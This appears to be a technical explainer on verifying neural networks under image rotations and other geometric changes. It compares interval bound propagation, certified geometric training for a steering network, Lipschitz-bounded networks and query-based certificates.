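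When no neurons are unstable, linear relaxation is exact for the box of pixel intervals, so all the remaining slack comes from the box. Halving each piece halves this slack, as it does with IBP, but the slack starts much lower because the weights can cancel. If the verifier also uses linear pixel bounds, each halving cuts the slack to about a quarter wherever the pixels' brightness changes smoothly. Reducing the slack a hundredfold then takes about ten times as many pieces, whereas IBP needs a hundred times as many.

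However, GPUPoly took 1.55 seconds per image, about 55,000 times as long as Yang and colleagues' verifier took per piece, on different hardware. Covering 2° either way in rotation pieces of 0.01° would take 400 runs of GPUPoly, or about ten minutes per image. The pixel intervals for each piece would be about as wide on average as under noise of 1/255, so the slack might be comparable to that in the 1/255 experiment, but only for a network as easy to verify as the one Müller and colleagues trained against attacks.

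## Why do augmentation and dropout leave bounds loose?

Augmentation and dropout are two standard ways to improve a network's performance on new images. Augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of its images, such as rotated ones. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one neuron. Yang and colleagues trained a steering network with both, and its certified ranges still covered almost every possible steering angle.

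### The steering experiment

Yang and colleagues took camera images from Udacity's driving data, cut off the top 200 of their 480 rows, and shrank the rest to 66 × 200 pixels. Their network follows a design that Nvidia published for steering in 2016. It has five convolutional layers, then linear layers with 100, 50 and 10 neurons, and a single output. They trained three versions, each for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), on images rotated by random angles of up to 2° in either direction.

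- The first version had only this augmentation and an ordinary squared-error loss.
- The second added dropout, which switched off each neuron in the first three linear layers with a probability of 50% at every step.
- The third used Certified Geometric Training (CGT), which adds the errors of the certified bounds to the loss. It had no dropout.

FGV then certified all three in the same way, with 4,000 pieces per image and IBP.

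| Training | Standard MAE | Certified MAE | Certified width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Steering angles run from −90° to 90°, so a certified width of 180° excludes no angle. The average of 178° is hardly better, since it means that at most about 3% of the images can have a certified range narrower than 90°. Dropout cut the standard error by a fifth but left the certified width almost unchanged, so a more accurate network is not necessarily easier to certify. CGT made the certified width 33 times narrower than augmentation alone did.

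CGT also had a lower standard error than augmentation alone, by 0.71°. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of the training images. Dropout reduces overfitting, and in their view the interval bounds in CGT's loss have a similar effect. But the network with dropout had an even lower error than CGT, by 0.51°. They did not train a network with both CGT and dropout, so it is unknown whether the benefits add up.

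The experiment ran each training method only once, so differences of half a degree in standard error could be partly chance, but the difference between 180° and 5.43° is too large for that. The experiment also covers only one dataset, one network design and one small range of angles, which leaves open whether the difference would be as large for another network or for rotations of 10°.

### Different weights, same training error

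Augmentation lowers the network's error at the angles it samples, but IBP's bounds depend on the absolute values of the weights, multiplied through the layers. Networks with very different weights can have the same error, so lowering the error need not tighten the bounds.

Suppose that two neurons in a steering network always have the same value, h, and that the network's output is a weighted sum of the two. The output is h whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 10.5 and −9.5. Both versions give the same steering angle for every image at every rotation, so augmentation cannot favour one over the other. But if IBP gives each neuron an interval of width w, the output interval has width w in the first version and 20w in the second.

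Dropout does distinguish between these two versions. When it switches off half the neurons at random, it doubles the values of the others to keep the average output the same. The output fluctuates from step to step, which adds h² times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. This extra error is 0.5h² in the first version and 200.5h² in the second, so dropout strongly favours the first.

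Dropout penalizes the sum of the squared weights, but the interval width depends on the sum of their absolute values. The two can differ greatly when the weight is spread across many neurons. All the networks in this table output h.

| Weights on neurons that all equal h | Extra error from dropout | Width of the output interval |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | h² | w |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5h² | w |
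| 10.5 and −9.5 | 200.5h² | 20w |
| Fifty of 0.11 and fifty of −0.09 | 1.01h² | 10w |

The penalty for the hundred neurons in the last row is almost the same as for a single neuron with a weight of 1, but the interval is ten times as wide. A hundred equal weights of 0.01 would still have a lower dropout penalty. But in a real network the neurons respond to different features, and weights of mixed sign help to fit the data.

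In the steering network, dropout also acts only on the linear layers. Each neuron in the third convolutional layer adds up 900 inputs. If all 900 change by the same small amount, some up and some down, most of the changes cancel. IBP computes the interval as if every change pushed the sum in the same direction. For random weights, this makes the interval about 24 times as wide as a typical real change, and the excess multiplies from layer to layer.

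To get a rough lower bound on the total, suppose that all the true outputs for an image are within 10° of straight ahead. For the certified range to reach 90°, the interval for at least one piece must extend at least 80° past a true output. The pixel intervals are at most about 0.0040 wide, so IBP must magnify them by at least 20,000° per unit of brightness. The real figure could be far higher, because the certified range is capped at 90°.

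### Measuring the looseness

Mao and colleagues measure this kind of looseness directly. They define a network's tightness as

tightness = (width of the exact output range over a box of inputs) / (width of IBP's range for the same box).

A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a tightness of 0.01 means that its range is 100 times as wide as the exact one. For ReLU networks, the exact output range over a large box is too hard to compute, so they use the limit for very small boxes, in which no ReLU switches on or off. Compared with exact solutions for a small digit classifier, this approximation had an average error below 0.5% for boxes up to the size used in training, and 2.2% for boxes twice that size.

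IBP bounds are already loose before training begins, as with the random rotations described earlier. Mao and colleagues prove that for eight linear layers with random weights, each at least 100 neurons wide, the expected tightness is at most about 0.0002. Augmentation and dropout can therefore leave the bounds loose without loosening them further, because nothing in an ordinary loss specifically tightens them.

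Mao and colleagues also measured tightness after training, using a four-layer CIFAR10 classifier under pixel noise of two sizes.

| Training | Tightness, noise 2/255 | Tightness, noise 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| On images altered by attacks (PGD) | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Certified training without IBP (COLT) | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| IBP bounds as a small extra term (IBP-R) | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| IBP on a small part of each box (SABR) | 0.182 | 0.950 |
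| IBP on the whole box | 0.803 | 0.977 |

Training with attacks is a stronger measure than augmentation because it searches for harmful changes instead of picking random ones, but it still left IBP's ranges about 1,000 times too wide at the smaller noise level. Separately, Mao and colleagues varied the size of the attacks from 0.00001 to 0.05 and found that training with them barely affected tightness. Training with the smallest of these attacks is close to ordinary training, because they hardly change an image.

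If a steering network had a tightness of 0.001, a piece over which its output could actually vary by only 0.09° would get a certified range of 90°. So a network whose output barely changes could still have the bounds that Yang and colleagues found. This is an inference from classifiers, since the table includes neither a regression network nor dropout. Tightness also doesn't include the slack from the box of pixel intervals.

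### How much of the 180° is real?

Without tested output ranges, which Yang and colleagues do not report for steering, their results cannot separate slack from real changes in the output.

Most of the 180° bound is probably slack, judging by the standard error. For one image, the outputs at two angles differ by at most the sum of the errors at those angles. The augmented network's average error was 6.07° on unrotated images. If it was similar at other angles, as augmentation is meant to ensure, then the outputs at any two fixed angles differ by at most about 12° on average. A real range of 180° would require sharp peaks at different angles for different images. Such peaks are possible, because over 50 epochs the network trains on each image at only about 50 random angles, which are 0.08° apart on average. But nearly every test image would need peaks in both directions, reaching −90° and 90°,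 which is hard to believe.

Some of the bounds' width must reflect real sensitivity, because a network has to respond to its input to be useful. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, trained a regression network with two layers of 16 neurons on 1,000 points to predict the travel time to the centre of Madrid from a place's coordinates. Chu tracked three certificates that bound or estimate how much the average error could rise if the data shifted slightly, and all three grew as the training error fell. One uses the network's actual slopes at the data points, with no layer-by-layer bounds, so at least some of the growth came from the network becoming more sensitive as it learned. This is thin evidence for steering, since the network had only two inputs and the certificates concern shifts in the data, not rotation.

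Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from classifiers. They trained these in several ways and certified them with FGV, allowing the digits to shift by up to 2 pixels in both directions and the CIFAR10 photographs to rotate by up to 10° either way.

| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: certified | CIFAR10: accuracy | CIFAR10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 99.4% | 0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |
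| Augmentation and attacks | 99.4% | 0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| CGT | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

The networks trained with augmentation alone had the same problem as the steering network. They had the highest or joint-highest accuracy, but FGV certified none of the 10,000 digits and only four of the 10,000 photographs.

For the digits, the failure to certify any images after training with attacks is mostly due to loose bounds. DeepG, a more precise verifier, certified 77 of 100 images under the same shifts on another network with the same design, also trained with augmentation and attacks. The two networks are not identical, but differences in training details are unlikely to explain the gap between 77% and zero.

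Training with attacks raised certification on CIFAR10 from 0.04% to 38.8%. The attacks changed individual pixel values by up to 2/255, so they may have made the network steadier or reduced its weights, but the results do not show which. The experiment did not include a steering network trained with attacks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from CGT an attack-based method could match.

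### One network, two verifiers

Running a more precise verifier on the same network is the clearest test of how loose the bounds are. Cohen and colleagues did this with FGV and their own verifier, Super-DeepG, on the first 100 test images of each dataset. For FGV, they used finer and finer pieces until the results levelled off or the GPU ran out of memory. The table shows FGV's best result in each case.

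| Classifier | Transformation | FGV | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained with attacks | Rotation ±30° | 70% | 98% |
| CIFAR10, trained with attacks | Rotation ±10° | 23% | 65% |
| CIFAR10, trained with attacks | Scaling ±1% | 24% | 75% |
| CIFAR10, trained with attacks | Shear ±2% | 23% | 69% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Scaling ±2% | 35% | 36% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Shear ±2% | 47% | 48% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Rotation ±5° | 10% | 18% |

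In the first four rows, many images that FGV could not certify were robust, so a failed FGV certificate is weak evidence of how such a network behaves. Super-DeepG differs from FGV in both its pixel bounds and how it bounds the network, so the table does not show which difference matters more.

The gap almost disappears in two of the last three rows. The dataset is Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and the classifier comes from VNN-COMP. The network had no geometric training, as Cohen and colleagues say, but it did have certified training against pixel noise. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* dates the benchmark to 2022, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that training gave the certified loss a weight of 99% and the attack-based loss 1%. Certified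 training for one kind of change may therefore tighten the bounds for others. The dataset and network size also differ from the first four rows, so training may not be the only reason. For rotation, FGV ran out of memory while its results were still improving.

The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN trained that network and also tried other training methods. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* reports that training purely with attacks gave networks that the team could not verify. Purely certified training gave less accurate networks that even IBP could verify easily. Combining the two gave networks that IBP could not verify directly under pixel noise, but α,β-CROWN certified more images on these networks than on those from purely certified training.

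Mao and colleagues found a similar result at the smaller noise level, where the network trained with IBP-R had a tightness of only 0.033, meaning IBP's ranges were about 30 times too wide. Yet 62.0% of images were certified for this network, compared with 51.3% for the network trained with IBP on the whole box, which had a tightness of 0.803. The 62.0% comes from an earlier publication and the 51.3% from a branch-and-bound verifier, so the verifiers may differ. Both results show that a more precise method can certify a network well even when IBP's bounds on it are loose.

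Looseness therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. Training has a large effect even when the verifier stays the same. With pieces of 0.25°, FGV certified none of the 100 rotated digits for the network trained with attacks, but 94.2% of 10,000 digits for a network of the same design trained with CGT. The 180° figure in the steering experiment comes from a network with ordinary training and a verifier that uses IBP, so it doesn't show that the network itself is uncertifiable.

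Two further tests would show how much of the 180° comes from each. Running the network on a few hundred rotations of each test image would give the tested width. Passing the same 4,000 boxes through the network with linear relaxation would show how much of the slack comes from IBP. auto_LiRPA, the library Yang and colleagues used, already supports linear relaxation.

### Why does FGV stop improving?

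Cohen and colleagues do not explain why FGV levels off, although finer pieces should in theory bring it ever closer to certifying every robust image.

Rounding is one possible cause. FGV runs on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that uses single precision by default, which gives about seven significant digits. At that precision, numbers between 8 and 16 are spaced about 0.000001 apart. The finest pieces in the CIFAR10 rotation test were 0.000002° wide. Over such a piece, the source point for a pixel at the edge of the image moves by about 0.0000005 pixels, which is less than that spacing. If FGV used the default precision, the computed boxes could no longer shrink in proportion to the pieces.

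The digits are harder to explain this way. FGV certified 70% of them both with pieces of 0.0025° and with pieces of 0.00025°. Even over the smaller pieces, the source point at the edge moves by about 60 rounding steps, so the boxes should have become nearly ten times narrower. Super-DeepG certified 28 more of the same 100 images, and such a large improvement in the boxes should probably have let FGV certify at least one of those. Something else in the program or the test set-up may be responsible. Repeating the runs in double precision and recording the box widths would help identify the cause.

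The levelling-off is less certain for Tiny ImageNet. In the shear test, FGV certified 47% of images at each of the last three piece sizes, but the smallest of these sizes was only a fifth smaller than the largest. Super-DeepG certified just 48%, so there may also have been little room for FGV to improve.

The same problem could limit finer splitting for steering. If IBP magnifies the pixel intervals by 20,000° per unit of brightness, the lowest value in the earlier estimate, then guaranteeing a slack of at most 1° requires about 640,000 pieces, each about 0.000006° wide. Over one piece, the source point at the edge of a steering image, 100 pixels from the centre, would move by 0.000011 pixels. Single precision has steps of 0.000008 pixels at that distance, so rounding would be almost as large as the movement the verifier has to bound. Splitting this finely would therefore need double precision,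 which is slower.

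## How does certified training tighten the bounds, and at what cost?

Certified training computes bounds on the output at every training step and adds their errors to the loss, so gradient descent narrows the bounds while it reduces the ordinary error. CGT, the method of Yang and colleagues, appears to be the only certified training method with published results for a regression network under rotation. The steering network had a certified width of 5.43° when trained with CGT, compared with 180° after ordinary training.

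### The CGT loss

For each training image x with label y, CGT picks a random angle θ between −2° and 2° and a small interval around it, from θ − ν to θ + ν. FGV bounds the pixels over that interval, and IBP turns the pixel bounds into a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the steering output. With squared error, the loss is

κ · (f(P(x, θ)) − y)² + (1 − κ) · [(l − y)² + (u − y)²] / 2.

The first term is the ordinary error at the sampled angle, as in training with augmentation. The second is the average squared error of the two bounds. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

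Let c be the midpoint of the bounds and r half their width, so that l = c − r and u = c + r. When the squares are multiplied out, the cross terms cancel and

[(l − y)² + (u − y)²] / 2 = (c − y)² + r².

The loss therefore penalizes bounds that are wide or far from the label. Suppose the label is 4°, the network outputs 5° at the sampled angle, and the bounds are [2°, 10°]. The bounds are 2° and 6° from the label, so their average squared error is 20. With κ = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5. The table shows how the second term changes if the bounds move or narrow.

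| Bounds | Distance term, (c − y)² | Width term, r² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2°, 10°] | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| [0°, 8°], same width but centred on the label | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| [4°, 8°], half the width | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The width term distinguishes between networks that have the same ordinary loss. In the earlier example of two identical neurons, weights of 10.5 and −9.5 gave the same output as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but the interval was 20 times as wide, so r² was 400 times as large.

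The average of the two squared errors is not an upper bound on the worst squared error. For [2°, 10°] the average is 20, but an output of 10° would have a squared error of 36. The worst squared error is at most twice CGT's average, though, so a small average still guarantees a small worst case. For the similar problem of bounding the distance between the internal values of two classifiers, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses the larger of the two squared errors, which is a true upper bound.

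### Why small random intervals are enough

A direct version of the loss would average the bounds over every piece of the angle range. With 4,000 pieces, one training step on a batch of 128 images would need 512,000 interval passes through the network. CGT needs only 128, because it draws one random interval per step. All the images in a batch share that interval, so FGV also computes its interpolation weights only once per step.

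Over many steps, the random loss has the same average as a loss covering the whole range. But the intervals for one image add up to only about 0.1° over all of training, which is 2.5% of the 4° to be certified. Training can still tighten the bounds at the other angles because the excess width comes mainly from the network's weights, which are the same for every angle and image.

A low average loss does not guarantee that every piece is good, so FGV has to check all 4,000 pieces after training.

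For steering, Yang and colleagues lower κ steadily from 1 to 0.5 over the 50 epochs of training, while the interval grows from zero to a width of 0.004° (ν = 0.002°). Training starts with the ordinary loss alone and ends with equal weights on the two terms. A gradual start matters because IBP's bounds on an untrained network are so wide that r² would be much larger than the steering error. The classifiers also trained on the ordinary loss alone for the first 15 to 30 epochs, but the steering network did not.

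Later work on classifiers dropped the gradual change in κ, apparently by mistake. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned four training methods for classifiers under pixel noise. For plain IBP training, the starting and final values of κ were among the most influential settings, and the best results often came from giving the ordinary loss more weight than earlier work had.

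Certification uses pieces 0.001° wide, a quarter of the final training width, so the network trains on a harder problem than the one it is certified on. Yang and colleagues recommend certification pieces about half as wide as the training intervals, and found little further gain from pieces narrower than a fifth of the training width.

### Choosing the interval size

An angle interval says little about how hard the bounding problem is, because the same 0.004° changes a large image more than a small one. Yang and colleagues therefore choose ν by looking at the pixels:

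1. Pick a trial value of ν and ten random angles.
2. For each training image and angle, compute the pixel intervals and note the widest one.
3. Average these widest values, and shrink ν until the average is close to a width that works for pixel noise, such as 4/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR10.
4. Train a network and test it on held-out images. If it is not accurate or certifiable enough, reduce ν and train again.

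The first three steps take less than a minute and need no training. For steering, the widest pixel intervals were 0.0151, close to 4/255 (0.0157), while the average width was 0.0028.

Wider training intervals generally raise the certified share and lower ordinary accuracy. The table shows this for two classifiers, with the certification pieces unchanged.

| Training interval | CIFAR10, rotation and shear: accuracy | Certified | Tiny ImageNet, scaling: accuracy | Certified |
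|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size setting as in certification | 73.5% | 45.6% | 28.5% | 9.4% |
| Size used in the main results | 70.1% | 51.0% | 26.1% | 15.2% |
| Largest size tried | 66.6% | 50.8% | 25.2% | 16.5% |

On CIFAR10, the largest interval lowered accuracy so much that the certified share fell slightly too.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training needs geometric bounds by using IBP with ordinary pixel-noise boxes around randomly rotated CIFAR10 images. Accuracy was 62.2% and the certified share under rotation was 46.4%, compared with 80.5% and 63.2% for CGT. However, the noise boxes were 0.0157 wide at every pixel, about 59 times the average width in CGT, so some of the difference may come from the size of the boxes rather than their shape.

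### Why loose bounds often train better

For classifiers under pixel noise, training with linear relaxation usually gives worse results than training with IBP, even though linear relaxation gives much tighter bounds on an ordinary network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of bounds (*On the Paradox of Certified Training*, 2021). They scored each kind's tightness on a network with ordinary training by adding up the share of images it certified across noise levels.

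| Bounds used in training | Precision score | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (keeps linear dependence except at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (CROWN for the output, IBP for the layers before) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Training with tighter bounds can give worse results because the optimization is imperfect. Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimizer, strictly tighter bounds could never certify fewer images than looser ones, because they certify at least as many even with the weights that are best for the looser bounds. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but did 3.1 points worse, so gradient descent must have found worse weights.

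One reason is that some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with a single neuron, max(0, x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the weight to learn. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by a line with slope 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. The slope is 0 when w is zero or negative, which gives a lower bound of 1, and 1 when w is positive, which gives a lower bound of w. As w rises past zero, the bound drops from 1 to almost 0.

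Suppose that w is 0.1 and training needs to raise this lower bound. The gradient points towards a larger w, but the bound rises slowly in that direction and reaches 1 only at w = 1. Reducing w to 0 would raise the bound to 1 at once, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. Tight bounds can also create many poor local minima where training gets stuck, a problem that Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity.

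Balauca and colleagues tested this explanation by smoothing the loss, and the ranking reversed. At each step, they estimated the average loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens sharp minima.

| Bounds used in training | Certified, ordinary gradient | Certified, smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly (equivalent to CROWN) | 90.04% | 91.88% |

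This is good evidence that optimization causes the paradox, but the practical gain is small. The best smoothed result is only 0.65 points above plain IBP training, and smoothing evaluates an already compute-intensive loss several times at each step.

IBP's looseness also matters less here than on a fixed network, because training reduces it. Mao and colleagues prove, for networks without ReLUs and under some assumptions about the weights, that a gradient step on the IBP loss leaves the bounds tighter than a step on the ordinary loss. A steering network trained with CGT presumably becomes tighter in the same way, but nobody has measured this.

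### Mixing bounds with attacks

Training purely on IBP bounds makes a network tighter than it needs to be, at the expense of accuracy. Newer methods therefore combine the bounds, which overestimate the worst case, with attacks, which underestimate it. Three of these methods differ in how they combine the two:

- SABR runs an attack and applies IBP only to a small box around the input it finds.
- MTL-IBP adds α times the loss from the bounds to (1 − α) times the loss from the attack.
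- CC-IBP mixes the network's outputs under attack with the bounds on those outputs, then computes one loss from the mixture.

None of these mixed losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still sound because a verifier checks the finished network separately. When Mao and colleagues gradually shrank SABR's boxes on a CIFAR10 classifier, accuracy and the share of inputs certified both rose until the boxes were 40% of full size, by which point tightness had fallen below 0.5.

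*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes all the leading methods as combinations of attack-based training and IBP. Distillation also trains the network to imitate another one, the teacher. De Palma added the imitation loss to CC-IBP and used teachers trained only against attacks. Such teachers are accurate but hard to certify. The results are averages over six training runs.

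| Dataset and noise | CC-IBP: accuracy | Certified | With a teacher: accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 63.5% | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 34.9% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 26.5% | 43.9% | 27.6% |

The students are still less accurate than their teachers. On CIFAR10 at 2/255, the teacher's accuracy was 88.2%, nearly seven points above its student's, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images for the teacher, compared with 64.4% for the student.

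Certified training has improved less than the number of new methods suggests. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, retuned existing methods and suggested that they all reach about the same certified accuracy on CIFAR10 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues confirmed this with an automated search of 300 configurations per benchmark. At 8/255, plain IBP training gave some of the best combinations of accuracy and certification, and the field has made only marginal progress since IBP was introduced. At smaller noise levels, the newer methods have an advantage, with SABR better for accuracy and MTL-IBP for certification. Kaulen and colleagues also found that tuning on the test images, a common practice, inflates the results.

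All these comparisons concern classifiers under pixel noise. None includes a regression network or rotation, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of input change.

A mixed loss for steering would be easy to write because CGT already combines an ordinary error with bounds. Replacing the random angle in its first term with the worst of several tested angles would give a loss like MTL-IBP's. Verification would be harder because networks from mixed training usually need a slower verifier than IBP. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image. A rotation certificate needs a separate run for every piece of the angle range, so this approach is practical only if the verifier needs few pieces or settles most of them quickly.

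### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another way to get a certifiable network is to limit how fast its output can change. A network f has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of images, where ‖x − x′‖₂ is the distance between them, measured as for the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of networks built to have a known L.

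Every network made of linear layers and ReLUs has such a constant, and multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound on it. For an ordinary network, this bound is usually far too high. For example, if one layer triples differences in the first of two values and leaves those in the second unchanged, and the next layer triples only differences in the second, each layer has a constant of 3 and the product is 9. Together, however, the layers triple both differences, so the true constant is 3.

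Lipschitz-bounded networks limit each layer's Lipschitz constant to at most 1, so the product of these constants is also at most 1. There are three main ways to do this. The first adds a penalty to the loss that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves distances, but the result is only approximately orthogonal. The second, used in most designs, computes the weights from free parameters with a formula that guarantees a constant of at most 1. The third changes the optimizer so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. Multiplying the final output by L then gives the whole network a constant of at most L.

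The range under rotation follows directly from the definition. If D is the largest distance between the original image and any of its allowed rotations, the output must stay within

[f(x) − L · D, f(x) + L · D].

This method needs one run of the network and a bound on D, but the range is often wide. For a steering image with 39,600 values, D is about 199 times the typical (root-mean-square) pixel change. If a 2° rotation causes a root-mean-square change of 0.05, D is about 10, and the range for a network with L = 1° per unit is 20° wide.

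Parameter splitting helps here too. Run the network at the centre θₖ of each piece, and let ρ be the largest distance between a centre image and any other image in its piece. The certified range is then

[minₖ f(P(x, θₖ)) − Lρ, maxₖ f(P(x, θₖ)) + Lρ].

The outputs at the centres are all real outputs, so the slack is at most 2Lρ. The published pixel widths for pieces of 0.001° give a pixel-box diagonal of roughly 0.15 to 0.35, which ρ cannot exceed. With L = 1° per unit, the slack would be at most about 0.7°, and computing the bounds would take 4,000 ordinary runs of the network and no interval propagation. It is unknown whether a network with such a small L could steer well. It could fit all labels exactly only if any two road images whose steering angles differ by 20° were at least 20 units apart.

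The range is loose when rotation changes the image in a direction that has little or no effect on the output. If the output depends only on the first of two pixels and rotation changes only the second, the exact width is zero, but the single-run range is still 2LD wide because L applies equally to every direction. The same problem affects a steering network that must respond strongly to the position of a lane marking but hardly at all to a tilt of the camera. Splitting reduces this slack because it shrinks ρ, while the outputs computed at the centres barely differ.

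The limit on L also restricts what a network can learn. According to Brau and colleagues, plain ReLU networks cannot represent even the absolute value function at the full slope the limit allows. Networks that sort the outputs of small groups of neurons, or that add each layer's input back to its output, can approximate any function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, provided they have a single output, as a steering network does. The standard attention layers used in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

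The certificate is sound only if L is not underestimated. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the range too narrow. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that declared a digit classifier robust on 98.42% of test images, although attacks within the certified radius succeeded on more than 1.58% of them. The networks in their review are mostly classifiers, and none has a published output range for regression under rotation.

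### Costs in accuracy, capacity and computing time

In regression, wide bounds can push a network towards outputs that are too small. Suppose that a network predicts every label perfectly, that the labels average zero and have a mean square of V, and that its bounds are centred on its predictions with half-width r. Multiplying all its outputs by s also multiplies the half-width by s, so the average CGT loss becomes

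(1 − s)² V + (1 − κ) s² r²,

which is smallest at s = V / (V + (1 − κ) r²). With κ = 0.5, typical steering angles of 10° (V = 100) and r = 10°, the best s is 0.67, and the network would steer 10° where the road needs 15°. With r = 2.7°, s is 0.96 and the effect almost disappears. Training can also tighten the bounds without shrinking the outputs, so this simple model shows a pressure on the network and not a prediction of its error.

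In the steering experiment, the network trained with CGT was in fact more accurate than the one with augmentation alone, though less accurate than the one with dropout. Classifiers usually pay more. In the earlier CIFAR10 comparison, CGT's accuracy was 3.2 points below that of augmentation. On Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues report these results for CGT:

| Network | Transformation | Accuracy | Certified |
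|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers | Shear ±2% | 27.3% | 18.7% |
| Seven layers | Scaling ±2% | 26.1% | 15.2% |
| Seven layers | Rotation ±5° | 26.0% | 13.1% |
| WideResNet | Shear ±2% | 35.5% | 25.7% |
| WideResNet | Scaling ±2% | 33.1% | 21.3% |
| WideResNet | Rotation ±5° | 32.2% | 17.4% |

The CGT experiments did not include the same networks trained without certified bounds, so the table does not show how much CGT reduced accuracy. De Palma's seven-layer network reached 43.9% on the same dataset with certified training against pixel noise. The training details and the kind of input change differ, but the gap suggests that newer methods could recover some of the lost accuracy.

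Tight IBP bounds also reduce a network's capacity, because they restrict which combinations of positive and negative weights it can have. In Mao and colleagues' tests of a four-layer CIFAR10 classifier at noise of 2/255, accuracy fell as the bounds got tighter, from 81.2% after training with attacks to 75.6% with SABR and 63.0% with IBP on the whole box. Wider layers made up for some of the loss. Extra depth helped only up to seven layers, and beyond that even the fit to the training images got worse. The steering network has nine layers, the last few of them narrow, so a shallower and wider design might be easier to train for certification.

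CGT itself requires modest computing resources. On an A100 graphics processor, training a steering network with CGT took 11.7 seconds per epoch, or about ten minutes for all 50 epochs, and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Yang and colleagues don't report training times for the steering networks without CGT, but they do for two classifiers. CGT took 18% longer per epoch than augmentation on CIFAR10 and about twice as long on digits. On both, it was faster than training with attacks. It needed about three times as much memory as augmentation on CIFAR10. The WideResNet needed 34 gigabytes and 98 seconds per epoch, using four A100s.

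Tuning and verification can take far longer than a single training run. For the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected on CIFAR10 at 2/255, final verification took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which configurations came out best. They argue that certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify. CGT already trains such networks for steering.

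## What can be guaranteed by querying the network alone?

FGV, DeepG and α,β-CROWN all need the network's weights because they compute bounds layer by layer. Other methods only feed images to the network and read its outputs. They work with any architecture and avoid bounds that loosen with each layer. But outputs at a finite number of angles cannot rule out a spike between two of them, so each method also needs a limit on how fast the output can change. That limit can come from a separate proof, an estimate based on the queries, or added random noise, which changes the network.

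### Searching over the angle

For one image, the output h(θ) = f(P(x, θ)) is a function of a single number. Suppose that K is a proved Lipschitz constant for h, so that the output never changes by more than K times the change in angle. If two neighbouring queries are w apart and give outputs a and b, then at every angle between them

(a + b)/2 − Kw/2 ≤ h(θ) ≤ (a + b)/2 + Kw/2.

The upper bound comes from adding a limit on how far the output can rise after the first query to a limit on how far it can fall before the second. The certified range is the smallest interval that contains these bounds for every gap between queries.

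The spiky function from the earlier worked example has an exact range of [2°, 5.35°]. Its steepest slope is 10.5° of output per degree of rotation, on the rising side of the spike, so K = 10.5.

| Spacing | Queries | Range from testing | Certified range | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 9 | [2, 4] | [−0.5, 6.5] | 3.65 |
| 0.1° | 41 | [2, 5.35] | [1.5, 5.4] | 0.55 |
| 0.01° | 401 | [2, 5.35] | [1.95, 5.355] | 0.055 |

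The nine queries still miss the spike, but the certified range includes it. The slack is at most Kw, so guaranteeing a slack of s over a range of 4° takes about 4K/s queries. If the proved K is a thousand times the real steepest slope, the verifier needs a thousand times as many queries as it would if K equaled that slope.

An even grid wastes queries. *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* (2017) recommends Shubert's algorithm when K is known, which searches for the maximum by always querying next where the current upper bound is highest. In the example, once the algorithm has found the peak of 5.35°, queries 0.25° apart are enough to show that no output outside the spike exceeds it.

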